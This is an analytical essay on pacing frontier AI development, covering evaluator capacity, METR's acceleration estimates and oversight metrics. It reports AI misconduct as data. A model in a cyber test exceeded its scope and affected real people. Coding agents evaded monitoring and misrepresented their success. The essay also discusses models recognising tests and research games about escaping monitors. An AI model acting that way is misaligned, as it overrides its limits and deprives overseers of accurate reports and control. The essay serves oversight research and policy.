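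The rate of research can also change. If the next generation of models tripled the speed of safety research, a year of work with those models would achieve as much as three years with today's, and slowing down now would delay their help. This favours slowing down later, once those models exist, provided that models good enough for the job aren't already too dangerous to use. The same models can also speed up capability research. The benefit of a slowdown therefore depends heavily on how much of its computing power and staff a company moves to safety, and slowing down doesn't by itself cause that move.

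### Too little, or too slow

The mathematician Olle Häggström compared Amodei's plan to slowing a car from 90 km/h to about 50 in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. In Häggström's view, the driver ought to stop. Amodei's second essay, in November, gave some figures, including a short waiting period that a later section covers. Häggström (2026) then changed the reduced speed in his analogy from 50 km/h to 85 in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*.

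Whether 50 km/h is safe depends on how far the driver can see. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so a car at 50 km/h needs about a third of the distance it needs at 90. If the driver can see that shorter distance, slowing down to 50 prevents the accident. But in Häggström's fog people can hardly see their own hands, so no useful speed is safe. Under a limit tied to oversight, developers would likewise have to stop if evaluators could vouch for almost nothing. Häggström and Amodei therefore disagree less about the rule than about how much evaluators can vouch for.

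Researchers could go on studying today's models during a complete stop, so the "gold mine" argument doesn't show that development should continue. Amodei's reasons for continuing have to be the benefits of AI, the risk that authoritarian states would build it first (which a later section takes up), and the chance to learn from slightly better models. He has a good case on the benefits. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he believes that AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years.

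On 15 September, at the San Francisco conference where Amodei repeated his call to slow down, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the industry to "run as fast as you can", according to a Guardian report excerpted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026). Nvidia gains from a race because it sells the chips that companies use to train their models. Still, if development is delayed, people will die who might have been saved. But by Carlsmith's estimate, a year's delay would be worth it if it cut the risk from misaligned AI by a percentage point or even less. To justify going as fast as possible, Huang would have to show that a year of safety research would reduce the risk by less than that.

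Rao (2026), in *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*, denies that one has to choose between pacing and speed: "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI." Events that summer lend this some support. Nolan reported that, over two months, the US government had Anthropic suspend two models for several weeks and forced OpenAI to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. Sudden interruptions like these could easily cost a company more than a steady pace that officials and customers can plan around.

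But going smoothly benefits a company only if it has to deal with the damage from its own accidents. In July, Hugging Face had to deal with much of that damage. A company that can leave this to others may still do better by rushing, so Rao's idea is a stronger reason for a rule that binds everyone than for restraint by one company.

### Who should set the pace

The companies' response looked like a breakthrough. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the four biggest AI labs all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on 12 September. Altman and Elon Musk both said they agreed with Amodei. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had already gone further. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quoted him as saying that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". He hoped that voluntary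 slowdowns would become commonplace until the companies had a shared set of safety standards.

Putting the call into practice was harder, as ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) observed. A chief executive can sincerely want everyone to slow down and still keep racing as long as the others do. Endorsing a slower pace required little of the companies until they had agreed on how much to slow down and who would check.

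In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026) objected to letting AI companies set the pace of development. He accepted that Amodei's concern was probably genuine, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race, preparing to sell shares to the public and telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion. Karpf argued that all of Amodei's proposals benefited Anthropic and that the company would revise them if they got in its way. Amodei cited bank supervisors as a precedent for embedded evaluators, but banks have supervisors because the government requires them and can threaten huge fines. Karpf expected that evaluators without that backing would either look for jobs at the far richer company they were assessing or be outmatched by its staff. He compared them to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before Enron collapsed.

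Amodei's proposal goes beyond self-regulation. He called on governments to require the other frontier companies to match Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators, and he wrote that some of the coordination would need government support. The bank comparison therefore supports finishing his plan as much as rejecting it. But Karpf has reason to worry about revision, since Anthropic had rewritten its own pause commitment seven months earlier. A company that writes the first draft of the rules can also shape them in its favour, even if a legislature passes them. Karpf would rather see existing authorities act, and cites former Federal Trade Commission chair Lina Khan's argument that the agency could do much more to hold companies liable for harm.

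Bihorac (2026) recounts in *When the Machine Builds Cities of Sand* that the historian Heather Cox Richardson raised the matter of consent, saying that the companies were deciding on a future and announcing it without having consulted the public. Richardson also highlighted Amodei's remark, in a television interview the day after his essay, that regulation is what gives the public and its representatives a say. Mowshowitz, writing about the July statement, accepted that any deliberate pace means some group choosing a path for everybody, and saw this as a reason to work out the best way to do it. Leaving the pace to competition wouldn't give the public a say either.

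The US government was the obvious body to act on the public's behalf, but its president was hostile. Donald Trump said "very negative forces" were raising exaggerated concerns, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. Citing the BBC, De Backer's *When the flooding cannot be stopped* (2026) reported that Trump had called the whole thing a hoax and alleged a conspiracy against AI and data centres from which only China benefits.

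A forecast that agents could take over the internet within a year may well be exaggerated, but the July attack is well documented. Hugging Face detected it, OpenAI admitted it and outside researchers read the agents' messages. Trump could still block most of the plan without winning the argument, because the July signatories had addressed their request to his government and Amodei's second and third steps relied on it. Letting evaluators into the companies was the step that needed the least from the federal government in September 2026.

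## How many models outside evaluators can assess, and how well

If developers may build only what outside evaluators have checked, the pace of development is limited by how many models the evaluators can assess in a given time (their throughput) and by how much they learn about each one.

### What one assessment takes

METR's updates page lists eight reviews and tests of AI companies between March and early November 2026. Only two evaluated a new model before its release, GPT-5.6 Sol in June and Claude Opus 5.5 in September. In the others, METR examined companies' risk reports or the systems they use to monitor their AI agents. In one, a single METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities. In October, after a similar three-week exercise with Redwood Research, METR reported gaps in OpenAI's monitoring too.

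Larger projects take longer. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought. The assessment period ended on 16 March, and METR published the report in May, when its findings were about nine weeks old.

Money probably isn't METR's main constraint. METR (2025) estimated that each of its main lines of work could make excellent use of about $5 million in 2026. In August 2026, METR announced that it had raised around $71 million in commitments in six months.

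The UK AI Security Institute also tests models directly. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test in which the institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute ran the test 43 times, with Anthropic's usual cyber safeguards off and internet access on, which was its standard practice. In nine runs the model went beyond the scope of the test and took actions that affected real people and organisations. The institute reported this on 4 August and no longer allows internet access as standard. Anthropic published its analysis of the model's behaviour on 23 October, more than eleven weeks later.

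Behaviour that appears in nine of 43 runs is hard to miss. But if a model misbehaves in only 1% of runs, and the runs are independent, there is about a 65% chance (0.99⁴³) that 43 runs will contain no example. Evaluators would need about 300 runs to reduce that chance to 5%. Looking for rare behaviour therefore takes far more computing power, and more time if the company restricts how much testers can use the model.

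Testers described such restrictions in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (July 2026). Some had only days to study a model before release, down from weeks. Researchers often shared a single connection to the model with other testers and soon reached its usage cap. Tests were also becoming more expensive. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, was asked for a harder cybersecurity benchmark built on serious, unpublished software flaws. One such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and Canal would have had to bid against the Russian and North Korean governments.

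These accounts come from testers, who have an interest in asking for more time and access. But they describe specific constraints, and deadlines got shorter just as models were getting better at recognising tests, which makes careful testing slower.

### An example of a queue

Suppose two teams of evaluators each need six weeks to assess a model, so together they finish one every three weeks on average. On 18 November 2026, Google DeepMind released its fourth model in seven weeks, according to the independent tester Artificial Analysis. In those seven weeks, the two teams could have assessed 7 ÷ 3 = 2⅓ models, leaving a backlog of 1⅔.

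The table extends this to a year, treating the work as continuous.

| Arrangement | Models released | Models the teams can assess | Backlog after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, six weeks per model | 29.7 | 17.3 | 12.4 |
| Three teams | 29.7 | 26.0 | 3.7 |
| Four teams | 29.7 | 34.7 | None |
| Two teams, three weeks per model | 29.7 | 34.7 | None |
| Two teams, one release every three weeks | 17.3 | 17.3 | None, if releases are evenly spaced |

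With two teams, evaluation of a model released at the end of the year would start about 37 weeks later. Google would have released another 21 models by then.

Adding teams stops the backlog from growing, but each model still takes six weeks to assess. If companies need approval only before release, four teams would let Google keep its pace, with every model coming out six weeks later. But if a company must wait for the verdict on one model before training the next, extra teams don't help it. It could build at most eight or nine models a year, even if training took no time, unless assessments became shorter.

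Evaluators could keep up with the queue by running shorter tests, but they may miss more. In the earlier example, cutting the runs from 300 to 43 raises the chance of missing the behaviour from 5% to 65%. If the July accounts are representative, companies had already chosen shorter tests to keep the queue short.

Some releases need less scrutiny. If two of Google's four models were minor variants of the other two, the teams would have only two full assessments to do in seven weeks and could keep up. But someone would have to decide which models were minor variants, and a company in a hurry would want to classify as many as possible that way.

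If four companies released models at Google's rate, evaluators would need 14 teams, or 84 people at six per team. That is few by the industry's standards, but finding them could still be hard, because they would need to understand frontier models well enough to recognise when a test has gone wrong, and AI companies want to hire the same people.

### What evaluators get to see

Even thorough outside testing of a finished model comes too late for some dangers. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for misalignment, argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests of the final version couldn't have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. It added that much of the risk depends on a company's own procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model. Outsiders can't find that out by questioning the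 model.

Anthropic committed in September to letting evaluators in, and its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access. The team's six members have company equipment and workspace and can use internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto the team's conclusions (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026). Anthropic's other evaluators, including the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, get less access and more limited rights to publish.

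Three weeks later, Anthropic used its right to redact parts of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how far AI was speeding up research at the company. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for them. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other AI developers go faster. METR had the right to disclose the redactions and describe which important evidence was missing, so readers at least know how much they have to take on trust.

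Anthropic's reason has some merit, because an evaluator who published a better way to train models would speed up the development that a limit is meant to slow. Companies also have to consider what might leak. In August, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and later probed its systems, though METR believed they hadn't reached anything sensitive.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November and named four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, the nonprofit research lab Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models.

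| Assessor | What it examines | Scope and output |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert oversight, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed access; a second assessment, of monitoring, is planned |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's alignment tests capture deception, manipulation and cheating | Six weeks from early December; one public report |
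| Goodfire | The inside of models, to monitor and debug training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers; some published |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the pilot's terms. Transluce's staff will see raw chains of thought, a large number of transcripts, selected internal tests and documents from OpenAI's safety cases. They can ask for more, but OpenAI decides, and Transluce will report what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. OpenAI pays for the computing power but not for the work. It must approve the individual staff members and can request redactions of non-public information.

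Transluce will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish results about such models. Internal models matter most for a limit on development because a company uses them to build the next ones. Transluce's full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so some people outside the company's management will see them. Transluce wrote that the arrangement is "not comparable" to employee-like access, and it plans a more complete assessment in early 2027.

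Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announced terms that are similar in some respects. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't use what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This protects OpenAI against gossip, but also gives it some control over what its staff can reveal. Apollo may say publicly when OpenAI declines to confirm something.

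Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors, since nobody had forced OpenAI to invite them. But he thought the pilots fell short of Altman's September pledge to match Anthropic's employee-level access. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* reported that the limits on its access could leave Apollo unable to determine whether models can act against users. An assessment like that would take six people four months and still not establish whether it was safe to continue.

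### Why METR agreed that the risk was low

A favourable verdict from an outside evaluator can establish little. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined the company's claim, in its August report, that the risk of catastrophe from its models' misalignment was low as of July. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right, but they agreed mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, rather than because of safeguards or alignment training.

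In Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the company had argued roughly as follows:

- The models are unlikely to have strong capabilities that they can hide.
- They are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that Anthropic hasn't noticed.
- If they have known misalignment, or hidden misalignment that appears only in certain contexts, Anthropic's safeguards are likely to prevent a catastrophe.
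- If they do have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed, the safeguards are only "somewhat likely" to prevent one.

The last point is weak, so much depends on the first two. Anthropic acknowledged that these could be wrong, because models might have stronger hidden capabilities than it believed or recognise tests more often. Their capabilities and tendencies might also change suddenly with scale.

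Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk, because a misaligned model that recognises the test can produce the same results as a well-behaved one. The reviewers also saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, which made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

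Under the rule, capability may grow only as fast as oversight. METR found that capability was still fairly low, but it had much less evidence that oversight was strong. This is a reason to tolerate the models Anthropic had in July. It doesn't support building more capable ones, because the main reason for thinking the risk low would weaken as capability grew.

Jurkovic and colleagues described their review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal report, under an older agreement that did not give them employee-like access. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

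METR had reached a similar verdict in May, when it reviewed Anthropic's February report on automated research. METR (2026) criticised a staff survey for its small sample and framing, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as negative. Based on that report alone, METR would probably have rejected the conclusion that the risk was very low. It accepted the conclusion because of later evidence, including its own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated research in any important field. Such evidence accumulates only after a model is in use, so evaluators deciding whether to allow a release wouldn't have it.

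In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the risk had been low, but found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed an early-warning threshold.

Cotra (2026) argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of outsiders "verifying" safety is premature, because researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to escape human control. Companies report results on alignment benchmarks, but training may only have taught the models to do well on them. If Cotra is right, adding evaluation teams would mostly produce more assessments of the same uncertain quality. Researchers would first need better methods, which they could develop faster if companies published more of the evidence. Publishing more would conflict with redaction, even where companies have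 good reasons to redact.

### A government gate with a deadline

Governments could make assessment compulsory. In June 2026 OpenAI proposed a framework under which the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's testing centre, would evaluate frontier models before release. Khan pointed out in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) that CAISI couldn't block a release, and that a developer could go ahead without the evaluation if CAISI missed its deadline. The requirement would therefore bind only "in proportion to CAISI's capacity".

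Suppose CAISI had the same two teams as in the queue example and models arrived at Google's rate. In 21 weeks developers would submit 12 models and the teams could assess seven, so in the long run developers could release five of every 12 models unassessed. A longer deadline would delay the first unassessed release but wouldn't change the proportion, because the backlog would grow until models began to miss the new deadline.

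Under this design, developers would have little reason to help CAISI grow, because slow testing could not delay a release past the deadline. Eight days after OpenAI's proposal, Anthropic proposed a regime modelled on US aviation safety, in which the government could block or reverse the release of models that fail their tests. If every model also had to wait for its test, the same two teams would limit developers to one release every three weeks.

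Developers can fairly object that holding back models until testers finish would punish them for the government's failure to hire enough testers. Patients and businesses would also wait longer for useful models, most of which might turn out to be harmless. And a government could stop AI development without passing a law by underfunding the agency. But allowing release whenever testing runs late would give the least protection when models are arriving fastest, which is when a speed limit is supposed to matter. Developers are also better placed than the public to press for more testers, and would have a strong reason to do so if delays held up their own products.

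As a compromise, when CAISI missed a deadline, the developer could release the model to a limited number of users, or without the tools that make it most dangerous, until CAISI finished its assessment. CAISI could also start with the models that show the largest jumps in capability. Neither arrangement would do much about models that companies use only internally.

The simplest remedy is to enlarge CAISI. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, recommended that Congress give CAISI at least $84 million a year and let it advise senior officials and frontier companies directly. The institute wanted policymakers to have better evidence than open letters and companies' private studies. The sum is modest, not much more than METR raised in commitments in half a year. It would be worth spending even without a speed limit, because the government needs to know what these models can do.

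Money wouldn't remove every bottleneck. Khan noted that the government also lacks access to the models, the latest testing methods and the developers' expertise. There is no agreed way to measure loss of control or recursive self-improvement, and OpenAI's framework would have CAISI work out the methods later, together with the companies whose models it evaluates. This creates a risk of capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. An agency that keeps updating its standards is always open to influence from those who understand the technology best, usually the developers.

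Khan would require public consultation and a stated reason for each change to binding rules. This would make capture harder, but it would also slow updates to tests, which can be out of date within months. Khan also suggested that the government might do the assessments itself. Because there are only about five frontier companies, this could be faster and more independent than building a private industry of assessors from scratch.

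### Independence and authority

Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that outside testers have to maintain good relations with AI companies because the companies give access voluntarily. A tester who complains too much may get less time with the next model. Chan thought voluntary access was the underlying cause of the short deadlines and limited access that testers face.

Gyges (2026) went further in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, arguing that METR is not a meaningful check because it has too few staff, Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has, and METR is too close to the company. METR has disclosed that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those companies' staff. Gyges thought METR would probably have to withdraw if it were subject to the rules for financial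 auditors.

METR's published work counts against the strongest version of this charge. It called Anthropic's evidence inadequate in May and again in October, which a mouthpiece for the company would be unlikely to do. But METR also agreed both times that the risk was low, so Anthropic had no reason to delay anything. The reviews therefore don't show how either side would behave if METR concluded that a model was too dangerous. The ties Gyges describes are also hard to avoid while few people outside the AI companies have the necessary skills. Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face has said, according to EconoTimes, that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access. Repeatable tests would also make personal ties matter less, since another team could check the result.

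Anthropic compared METR's team to resident bank examiners, as Amodei had done in September. Examiners read documents, question staff and report what they find, and METR's team can do much of this at Anthropic. But Karpf's objection to the comparison still holds, because a bank can't dismiss its examiners, and the agency that receives their reports can order the bank to change.

Evaluators don't need that power themselves if somebody else has it and can act on their findings. Amodei proposed in November that legislation should include embedded evaluators, which would at least make it harder for a company to withdraw their access. As of early December 2026, Anthropic could still train its next model even if METR published a warning that the model was too dangerous to train.

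## Measuring progress and oversight inside Anthropic

METR's reviews concluded that the risk was low, but setting a speed limit requires numbers for how fast capability is growing and what share of AI agents' actions their overseers can catch. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, released on 17 September 2026, proposed three measurements: how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people can oversee the actions of AI agents, and how a company allocates its computing power. Anthropic included a snapshot of its own figures. It expected these figures to change if companies agreed on pacing, and planned to have embedded evaluators monitor them.

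### The share of research that Claude leads

Anthropic wants to track how much of the work of building the next version of AI is done by AI rather than people. Campbell (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* that the company's model Claude led 26% of its AI research and development as of September.

This share doesn't measure how fast research is going. If Claude finished its 26% instantly and people did the other 74% as before, a project that used to take 100 days would take 74, so research would go about 1.35 times as fast. METR later estimated the actual speed-up at around 2 times. One likely reason for the difference is that people also use AI in the work they lead themselves.

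The share also depends on what counts as work. In *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), an Anthropic researcher recalls colleagues skipping some experiments because coding a single idea could take a day or two. With AI's help, they try far more. If Claude leads 260 of 1,000 tasks and then takes on 480 small experiments that nobody would otherwise have run, its share rises from 26% to 50%, even though it hasn't replaced anyone and most of the experiments may lead nowhere.

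Some tasks also matter much more than others. METR found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself, though Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life". A company could reach 50% without getting close to recursive self-improvement, or get close at 30% if that share included the most important decisions.

The trend is probably more informative than the level. The writer Benjamin Todd extrapolated Anthropic's data and projected that Claude would lead most of the company's research by mid-2027, with near-full automation plausible by the end of that year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, noted that this projection agrees with other methods. However, the projection assumes that the remaining tasks are no harder to hand over than those Claude already leads.

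### Where the computing power goes

Measuring computing power tracks the resources used to build more capable models. In principle, it shows whether a company that says it is slowing down has moved any resources from capability to safety. A later section discusses caps based on the split between the two.

The share of a company's computing power that goes to safety can rise while the amount left for everything else also grows. If a company has 100 units and uses 10 for safety, 90 are left. If its total doubles and safety's share rises to 15%, 170 are left. A company therefore has to report totals as well as shares. It also has to decide what counts as safety, because training a model to follow instructions more reliably makes it safer in some respects and also makes it a better product.

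METR had planned to check how Anthropic split its computing power between capabilities and safety. Anthropic dropped the check midway through METR's visit, before METR had reached any conclusion, as Bot Mutiny reported in *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Outsiders therefore still have to rely on Anthropic's own account of the split.

Tracking training compute alone could miss a large acceleration in AI progress, even if the figures were accurate. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain why Anthropic's models were improving faster.

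### METR's estimate of the acceleration

METR tried to measure the speed of progress. It had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They held about fifteen interviews and examined benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and data on how employees used AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for data analysis. Anthropic also provided scores for unreleased models. METR didn't ask to test those models itself.

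The main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into a single score. METR compared how fast the scores rose from March 2024 to October 2025 with how fast they rose afterwards. For models that Anthropic never released, METR could use the date when most employees got access.

| Analysis | Pace since October 2025 (earlier pace = 1) |
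|---|---|
| Main analysis of Anthropic's models | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Alternative analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2; neither 1.3 nor 3 would be surprising |

The confidence interval understates the uncertainty. According to Brinsa, it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include. Changing the assumed distribution of task difficulty produces values from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well. METR's overall judgement also drew on evidence it couldn't publish, and not everyone on the team agreed with that judgement.

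METR offered two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models. The benchmarks are also becoming less informative as models near the maximum score. CORE-Bench, for example, tests whether a model can reproduce published research, and Anthropic reported in June that models had gone from about 20% to saturating it in fifteen months. AECI also mostly covers tasks with clear answers, so nobody knows how far the result applies to messier work.

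Mowshowitz reports that including unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. With public models alone, one could still argue that Anthropic made a single leap with Claude Mythos, its larger family of models, and then continued at the old pace. An anonymous commenter replotted METR's public data in *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) and found that a leap fits quite well if progress after it is also 1.63 times as fast as before.

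A leap and a lasting acceleration call for different responses. METR's later trend is about 29 points a year, which implies about 15 a year before that. If oversight can keep up with 15 points a year, a single leap of 10 points leaves overseers 10 points behind until they catch up. A lasting acceleration to 29 points a year leaves them another 14 points behind every year.

### How much of it is due to AI

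METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration as of October 2026, though it thought other factors had probably played a large role in late 2025. If the pace doubled and AI supplied 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.8 times the old pace.

The blogger nostalgebraist suggested another explanation in a comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it began using large-scale reinforcement learning to train models to reason. Coding agents weren't good enough then to explain the speedup. Anthropic's progress doubled in speed about a year later, perhaps because it was getting the same benefit from the same technique.

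The public data can't rule this out. It fits METR's view of late 2025, and it would help explain why the acceleration looks smaller across all developers. METR believes that AI had become the main cause by October 2026, but most of its reasons are redacted. The cause doesn't affect whether a company exceeds a limit on the speed of capability growth. But it matters a great deal for what happens next, because a company can adopt a new training method only once, whereas better AI researchers can build even better ones.

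Anthropic redacted key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year. Readers can't check the analysis behind this finding, and METR added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder in charge of its scaling policy, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them as protecting commercially sensitive details.

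In METR's favour, its team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, so it wasn't simply confirming what it already believed. The team also disclosed that one member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict had reviewed the member's work.

### Twelve times the productivity, twice the progress

Anthropic employees said in informal polls that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, showed that this could be compatible with models improving only twice as fast, although the two figures seem inconsistent. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

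Capability grows through extra training compute (at a rate c) and through better algorithms (at a rate s), so the old pace is s + c. To double it without faster growth in compute, the new rate for algorithms has to satisfy

s′ + c = 2(s + c), so s′ = 2s + c.

Algorithms must improve 3 times as fast if c equals s, and 2.5 times as fast if c is half of s. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share in it are both uncertain.

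Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If labour and experiments matter equally, progress on algorithms grows with the square root of labour, so making progress 2 to 3 times as fast takes 4 to 9 times the labour. New ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which brings Cotra's estimate to about 10 times the labour.

The agreement with the staff polls is striking, but it is weak evidence. If labour mattered twice as much as experiments, tripling the rate would take only about 5 times the labour. The polls were emoji reactions on Slack, and METR had warned in May that people struggle to give calibrated answers to such surveys. Still, the calculation shows why a limit shouldn't rely on reports of personal productivity, which could rise tenfold while capability growth only doubles.

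Twofold progress matters because it is a threshold in Anthropic's policy. According to Cotra, an Anthropic model crosses it when progress is twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the reason. Anthropic's remaining conditional promises to delay apply to models this capable. In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below 2 and said the true figure was plausibly higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

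By early November Anthropic was telling prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra thinks it already had. That is a reasonable reading of METR's report, but METR also warned that Anthropic's progress may have been unusually slow before October 2025. If so, doubling that pace might still fall short of twice the fastest sustained rate. The threshold is 2 and the estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9, so the choice of baseline can determine whether Anthropic has met the threshold.

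### Coverage and detection

Anthropic measures oversight by how well it can see what AI agents do on its systems and intervene. Coverage is the share of actions that a person or an automated system checks. Detection is a separate quantity, the share of bad actions that those checks would catch.

Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, asks users to approve commands before it runs them. *Approval is not oversight* (Unless, 2026) reports Anthropic's figures, which accompany a trial with 1,053 paid testers. Users approved 97% of requests, and human review caught 13.6% of dangerous commands, while an automated check caught 89%. People could have stopped every command they were shown, so coverage was complete, but they missed about six out of seven dangerous ones. Anthropic published these figures when it made automatic checking the default, so it had a reason to highlight the comparison. Even so,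 if a company reported only that a human had approved every action, we would learn very little about how well its oversight worked.

If bad actions are equally likely everywhere, the share caught is coverage multiplied by the detection rate. But they may well be more common where nobody is looking, which would make the share caught lower.

| Actions checked | Bad actions that fall under a check | Detection | Bad actions caught |
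|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 13.6% | 13.6% |
| 95% | 95% | 89% | 85% |
| 95% | 80% | 89% | 71% |
| 95% | 50% | 89% | 45% |

In the last row, agents do half of their damage in the 5% of activity that nobody checks. This is plausible, since Anthropic's August risk report described agents with access to sensitive resources that had gone unmonitored.

Coverage is fairly easy to measure, because a company can count its agents' actions and see which ones passed through a monitor. Detection is harder to measure, because nobody knows how many bad actions there were. If a monitor blocks one action in a thousand, the agents may be behaving well or the monitor may be missing most of their bad actions. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) reports that, among 8,600 real coding sessions, about 2% contained a severe case of an agent evading monitoring and about 2% contained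 a severe case of an agent misrepresenting its success. At that rate, 100,000 sessions would include 2,000 with severe evasion. A check that catches 89% of them would miss 220, and one that catches 13.6% would miss more than 1,700. The true rate may be higher, because the study counted only the cases its methods found.

Apollo Research wants evaluators to test coverage and detection as separate claims. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) adds a third, that the monitors are trustworthy. Developers often build monitors from their own internal models, so a flaw in one model could affect both the agent and its monitor.

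### Overseer and overseen on one scale

To measure detection, evaluators have to plant bad actions or have a model attempt them, and the result depends on how capable that model is. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek et al., 2025) studied this with games between a Guard, which tries to keep control, and a Houdini, which tries to escape it. The study tested many pairings of language models and rated each model separately in the two roles.

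They used Elo ratings, which come from chess. If the Guard has rating G and the Houdini has rating H, the Guard's chance of winning is

p = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)).

With equal ratings, the Guard wins half the time. If the Houdini is 200 points ahead, the Guard wins 24% of the time, and if it is 400 points ahead, the Guard wins 9%.

These ratings measure skill at one game. For general ability, Engels and colleagues used ratings from Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two models gives the better answer. They expected skill at a game to stay flat until a model is capable enough to play, then rise in a straight line with general ability, and level off once the model plays perfectly. A simple counting game followed this pattern. They then fitted lines for four games that resemble oversight.

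| Game | The Guard's task | Effect of greater general ability | Guard's success at a general gap of 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Find the secret killer among the players | Both improve, Guards faster | 13.5% |
| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is right | Guards improve, Houdinis hardly | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot hidden malicious behaviour in a program | Houdinis improve much faster | 10.0% |
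| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping a fictional company | Guards improve, Houdinis hardly | 9.4% |

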